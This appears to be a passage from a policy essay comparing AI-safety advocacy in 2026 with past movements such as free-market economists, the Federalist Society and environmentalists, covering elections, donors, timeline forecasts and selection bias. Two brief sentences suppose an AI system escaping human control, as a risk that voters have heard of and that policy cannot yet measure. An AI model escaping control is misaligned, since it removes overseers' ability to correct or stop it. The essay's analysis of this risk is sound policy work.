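Leicht's prediction that other causes would take over came partly true. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. But in a national survey of 1,000 adults that August, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win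 the Midterms* (2026).

Local bans on data center construction might help people who want AI to develop more slowly, though they don't make AI models safer and companies can build elsewhere. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity.

The wider coalition also did not agree on what it wanted. In September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the same conference on the dangers of AI, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Sanders and Casar were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders also wanted to halt data center construction and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, asked the audience to support a much smaller bill. The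 groups had opponents in common more than a goal, which is close to what Rogers had feared.

Opponents called the concern manufactured, as Leicht had predicted. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) said the political reaction to Amodei's essay "seemed anything but organic". The White House made similar accusations, but they do not seem to have reassured voters, two-thirds of whom said by Election Day that AI would do more harm than good.

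The issue could still become partisan, as environmental policy did after the 1970s. More than half of Republicans in the August survey opposed local data centers, yet the elections mostly rewarded Democrats who campaigned against the industry and unseated Republicans who had wanted stricter rules. Hashim, who edits Transformer, doubts that AI decided many votes but thinks the result makes a strong federal law much more likely. If Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Trump would probably still have to sign the law.

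### The coming money from laboratory shares

Leicht supports spending on politics but worries about who will receive the money. Many AI lab employees will become very rich when their companies go public, and some want to spend their money on AI policy. In *The Flood* (2026), he warns that only a few organizations have the staff and contacts to use these donations, and that they mostly follow the same strategy. Donors will give to the groups with the best-known records, which will then grow and attract more donors. Legislators with other ideas about AI safety may find nobody to support them.

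His example is the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published as a draft in June 2026. The draft offered safety groups much of what they had wanted. It would have required regular outside audits of the largest developers and given the government's testing institute, CAISI, $100 million a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

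Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan over the limits on states. Leicht complains that the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions, and that one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the alliance that defeated the moratorium in 2025 could not easily accept a compromise a year later, because many of its members cared more about child safety or jobs than about catastrophic risks. This fits his earlier claim that a movement has trouble changing its demands.

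Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. Many House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election, and Republican leaders were also skeptical. The groups that rejected the draft may also benefit from waiting, since Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027. But if Hashim is wrong, those groups will have given up a chance to build support for outside audits while AI companies kept developing more powerful models.

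Leicht wants donors to create more organizations, with different positions and contacts in both parties, before the money arrives. This would reduce the damage if one strategy fails, though the new groups might work against each other in Congress. The groups would need time to hire staff and earn legislators' trust, and Leading the Future has already set aside more than $20 million for 2028.

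## Which lessons carry over to AI safety

Vaughan, in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016), urged effective altruists to learn from the free-market economists' long investment in talent and vision. But Steven Teles, who studied the conservative legal movement, warned against copying any movement's organizations.

### Vaughan's advice and Teles's warning

Vaughan drew three main lessons from the free-market economists. They sought influence in universities before seeking it in government. They described the free society they wanted as well as criticizing socialism. And they paid for promising thinkers to study and write when universities would not hire them. Vaughan thought effective altruists were already good at finding talent but mostly looked for people their own organizations might employ, and that they should develop original thinkers too.

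He was cautious about these lessons because successful movements rewrite their histories and tactics from the 1940s may not work today. He also gave luck a large role, quoting the historian Jones. Margaret Thatcher might have lost power during the recession of the early 1980s if Britain had not fought the Falklands War, or if Labour had chosen the moderate Denis Healey as its leader.

In a warning that Open Philanthropy quotes at length, Teles said the most serious mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organizations. The Federalist Society worked because conservative law students were isolated and had no network, and a movement with different weaknesses needs something else. He thought others could learn more from how conservatives dealt with their failures. They criticized their own groups harshly and relied on new organizations to do what the old ones could not.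 They also changed their ideas, moving over decades of debate from judicial restraint to the framers' intentions and then to the original meaning of the Constitution's text.

The Hewlett Foundation's campaign against neoliberalism is a partial test of whether the Mont Pelerin Society's method can be copied. But Econlib's *Quinn Slobodian and Some Unlikely Admirers of the Mont Pelerin Society* casts doubt on whether the campaign used that method, since the Mont Pelerin movement's leading theorists and think-tank directors mostly stayed out of office. Hewlett's writers reached government much faster, but they depended on a president who served one term.

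AI safety in 2026 already has fellowships, donors and a dense network, so it does not have the problem the Federalist Society solved. Its opponents also use that network against it. By Teles's reasoning, another society to introduce its members to each other would do little. A group trusted by Republicans who distrust effective altruism might do more.

### The eight cases side by side

The table counts the years from each movement's start to its first major policy result. Both dates are matters of judgment.

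| Movement | Main channel | Years to first major result | Who gained materially | What opened the window | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economists | Ideas | 1979 − 1947 = 32 | Large companies, high earners | High inflation and unemployment | Money targets, under 10 years; lower top tax rates, over 40 |
| Chicago antitrust scholars | Ideas | 1977 − 1950s = 18 to 27 | Large companies | New Supreme Court justices | 49 years so far |
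| Federalist Society | People in posts | 2020 − 1982 = 38 | Regulated companies | Three vacancies in four years | 6 years so far |
| Chilean economists | People in posts | 1975 − 1956 = 19 | Conglomerates | A coup, then failure to control inflation | Market economy, about 50 years |
| RAND analysts | People in posts | 1961 − 1946 = 15 | No particular industry | A new defense secretary | Budget system, over 40 years |
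| Pugwash scientists | Ideas | 1972 − 1957 = 15 | Both governments saved money | Costly defenses that worked poorly | 30 years |
| Environmentalists | Mass mobilization | 1970 − 1967 = 3 | The public, with small gains for each person | Visible pollution and a presidential race | Clean Air Act, 56 years so far |
| Emissions-trading economists | Ideas | 1990 − 1966 = 24 | Plants that could cut cheaply | The 1988 election | Market, about 17 years; lower emissions, still |

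The median lag is about 20 years, but choosing a different starting date can change a lag by decades. The free-market economists took 41 years counting from the Paris meeting of 1938, or 24 counting from 1955, when Antony Fisher founded his institute. Emissions trading took 24 years from Thomas Crocker's proposal but only two from Project 88. The environmental lag of three years starts with a Senate aide's memo in 1967, and would be 78 years if it started with the founding of the Sierra Club in 1892.

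The lag also depends on the end date. Justices affiliated with the Federalist Society first formed a Supreme Court majority in 2018, and Amy Coney Barrett's appointment in 2020 brought their number to six. But Merriam (2023), a conservative critic, argues that the society's influence over nominations had produced few conservative rulings. He thinks most of the supposed victories only stopped the law from moving further left. The 2022 decision that overturned *Roe v. Wade* would probably meet his standard, which would make the lag 40 years.

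The choice of starting date can just as easily make AI safety's own record look slow or fast. California's 2025 law came 25 years after Eliezer Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, but only three years after the release of ChatGPT.

### Whether there is enough time

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a simple way to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, so the gain over normal speed was 1. He thought this gain doubled every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers once it reached about 19, which is 20 times normal speed.

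months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

This points to the spring of 2028. If the gain doubled only every ten months, the date would move to early 2030.

By November the group expected even less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029. The group was reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group published quickly and warned that its model might contain errors.

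Other forecasters expect much longer timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the institute's definition, which requires a system to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that replaced AI researchers might not meet that definition.

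Recent results favor the faster forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to distrust a median forecast of 2050, but 18 months of results can't establish that 2027 is right.

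A program that started in 2026 and took the median 20 years would produce its first major result in 2046. That is barely in time if the experts are right and far too late if the AI Futures Project is right. The 25 percent chance by 2039 leaves only 13 years, and only the environmental lag, out of the eight, is shorter than that.

But movements had often already written their proposals and spent much of these lags waiting for an opportunity. The theory of emissions trading was complete by 1972, six years after Crocker's paper, but the opportunity to use it came 18 years later. The Chilean economists had most of their program by 1970. AI safety has been preparing since the 2000s and has already had its first crisis, so most of its lag may be over. Public concern can also grow quickly. Open Philanthropy cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more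 attention to air and water pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970.

The fast forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. A movement that won an early, partial slowdown would gain time for its slower methods. Measures that could pass within a year or two are therefore more valuable than their direct effects alone would make them. This also counts against starting a university program whose first graduates would reach senior posts in the 2040s.

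### Who would profit

Vaughan, like Muehlhauser, thought business support was probably crucial to the free-market economists' success. AI safety may find such support harder to get, because it mostly asks companies to accept delay and expense, while its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes to everyone. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, adds that restraint is harder to argue for in AI than in energy, because people claim AI could bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels.

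Environmentalists are the main counterexample. Open Philanthropy points out that their work often obstructed big business, while its benefits were spread thinly and were often distant and uncertain. They still won, partly because voters could see and smell the pollution. Many voters have heard of an AI system escaping control, but few have seen it happen.

Rich allies can also be a liability. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* reports that the first conservative law firms could not fully escape the charge that they were fronts for business. Vaughan also warns that allies may distort the program. In free-market theory, reckless lenders should bear their own losses, but governments that claimed to follow it repeatedly rescued banks.

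AI safety has a few potential allies with money at stake. Auditors and security firms would gain customers from strict rules, and Anthropic supports regulation, though opponents already accuse it of trying to burden its rivals. AI safety is worse placed in this respect than the economists and lawyers were. The environmental movement's record suggests that AI safety could still win without such allies if enough voters cared, and the law firms' record suggests that it should avoid depending on one company.

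### Posts that a network can fill

According to Somin's *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (2009), Teles's most important finding was that lasting legal change requires a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges who are able and willing to bring it about, as well as voters or interest groups who want it. AI safety fellowships have created a supply of trained people, but AI policy has no position quite like a federal judgeship. A judge appointed at 40 may decide cases for decades, and no later president can remove her for disagreeing. Most officials who work on AI can be replaced by the next administration, and the current administration is openly hostile to effective altruism.

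RAND's analysts also held posts they could lose, but their budgeting system lasted for decades after they left. They turned their ideas into a procedure that other people had to follow every year. AI safety staff in a government testing institute could do the same by writing the standard tests that companies and auditors use. But the RAND analysts had a defense secretary who wanted their help and could overrule the generals.

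The AI safety field's main advantage over earlier movements is that some of its members work inside AI companies. Nobody in the Chicago School ran a large company that antitrust law threatened, whereas people who fear advanced AI run Anthropic and hold senior jobs at other AI companies. They know what the newest models can do and could change how their companies train them without waiting for a law. But they also have to compete, as Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause shows.

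Teles also points out that judges went to Henry Manne's courses, and law students to Federalist Society debates, because they found them stimulating. The contacts that later helped people find jobs were a by-product. A program that exists to place people in government is easier to attack, as critics of the Horizon Fellowship have shown. A fellowship that people would join for the research alone may build the same contacts while attracting less suspicion, though it will place fewer of its alumni in government.

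### A proposal ready for use

The writer Roman Krznaric argues that rapid change needs a crisis, ideas ready to replace the old ones, and a disruptive movement. *Notes from the other existential risk* applies his theory to AI safety and concludes that the field has the ideas but lacks the movement. Proposals such as the outside audits in the draft Great American AI Act are ready, and other states could copy the California and New York laws. The essay also concludes that without steady pressure, the attention after the Hugging Face attack will fade, as it does after floods and heat waves.

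In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht doubts that either a crisis or a movement will be enough. When voters worry about AI, legislators can respond with weak laws on jobs or child safety. Because some states already have transparency rules and the federal government has a testing institute, legislators have little reason to go further on the most dangerous models. Adopting the easy proposals may have left little demand for harder ones. Leicht was arguing for compromise, which gave him a reason to stress how little leverage safety groups had. The widespread demand for AI rules in the November elections somewhat weakens his view, but those voters mostly cared about issues other than loss of control.

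By 1990 officials knew how to measure sulfur dioxide, how much to allow and what to charge for violations. Nobody can yet measure how likely an AI system is to escape control, or specify a test that a much more capable system would have to pass before its release. Policymakers could adopt a reporting rule now, but they don't yet have a rule that would reliably prevent a catastrophe.

Technology forcing, which Senator Howard Baker supported for car exhaust in 1970, offers a partial answer. Legislators could forbid companies to release a system until they had shown it was safe, and leave the companies to work out how. But carmakers only had to reduce measurable gases, and when they missed their deadline, Congress could safely give them more time. A company that released a model it wrongly believed was safe might not be able to correct the mistake.

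### Opponents with more money

The two sides' main campaign groups spent similar amounts in the 2026 elections, but the donors who oppose strict rules have much more to give. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million. Together the two pairs gave $166 million, though not all of it concerned AI, while Public First spent just over $63 million.

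Opponents also need to win only once, because a federal bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, as NDTV Profit explains. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on most of them did not change over four years. AI companies can keep building while Congress does nothing.

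The same obstacles can protect AI safety's victories, as they did when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. On that issue, safety groups only need to stop their opponents from passing a law.

The AI industry's political spending has bought it less than some people expected. Before the election, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) quoted a campaign finance expert who said the spending was "absolutely going to pay off" in the new Congress. Then voters turned against the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that legislators will now fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. He may be right while the public is paying attention, but the environmentalists needed lawyers to keep their gains once public attention to their cause faded.

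### What studying winners leaves out

Every case in the table had some success, which is why historians wrote about it and funders noticed it. This creates selection bias, the error of picking cases in a way that is linked to the result one wants to explain. Suppose 200 movements try to change policy, 160 that fund fellowships and 40 that do not, and a tenth of each group succeeds. A strategist who studies only the 20 winners will find that 16 of them, or 80 percent, had fellowships and may conclude that fellowships helped, although movements without them succeeded at the same rate.

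Muehlhauser's case studies include two fields that hardly grew. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and about 250 people had been preserved half a century later. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal, developed mainly by the engineer Eric Drexler, to build tiny machines that would assemble almost anything atom by atom. When the American government started a large nanotechnology program, it mostly left Drexler out and paid for more conventional chemistry and materials science.

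Muehlhauser noticed that the two fields had made similar mistakes. Their advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. Those scientists resented the attention and kept the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist's history, which may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue called cryonicists frauds, changed their society's bylaws to exclude them, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

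AI safety has mostly avoided this. The field produced a large body of technical research before it turned to the public, and leading computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio share its fears. Campaigners who describe all AI developers as reckless could still alienate the engineers whose cooperation they need.

The two failures are weak evidence about publicity, though. Muehlhauser admits that both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Some successful movements also grew through popular books, such as Singer's *Animal Liberation*.

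A better study would choose movements without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) did this by sampling 53 American groups that had challenged the existing order between 1800 and 1945. Gamson found that formal, centralized groups won more often, and that groups trying to remove their opponents from power nearly always failed. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data in 1980 and concluded that organization had made little difference. He found that groups that did not try to displace anyone usually won something eventually, and that when they won depended heavily on national crises such as wars and depressions.

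Goldstone's result supports Milton Friedman's view of crises more than Hayek's faith in slow persuasion. It also suggests that campaigners who want rules for AI companies are more likely to succeed than those who want to shut the companies down. But most of Gamson's groups were unions, reform societies and radical parties, not networks of experts, and success could take decades.
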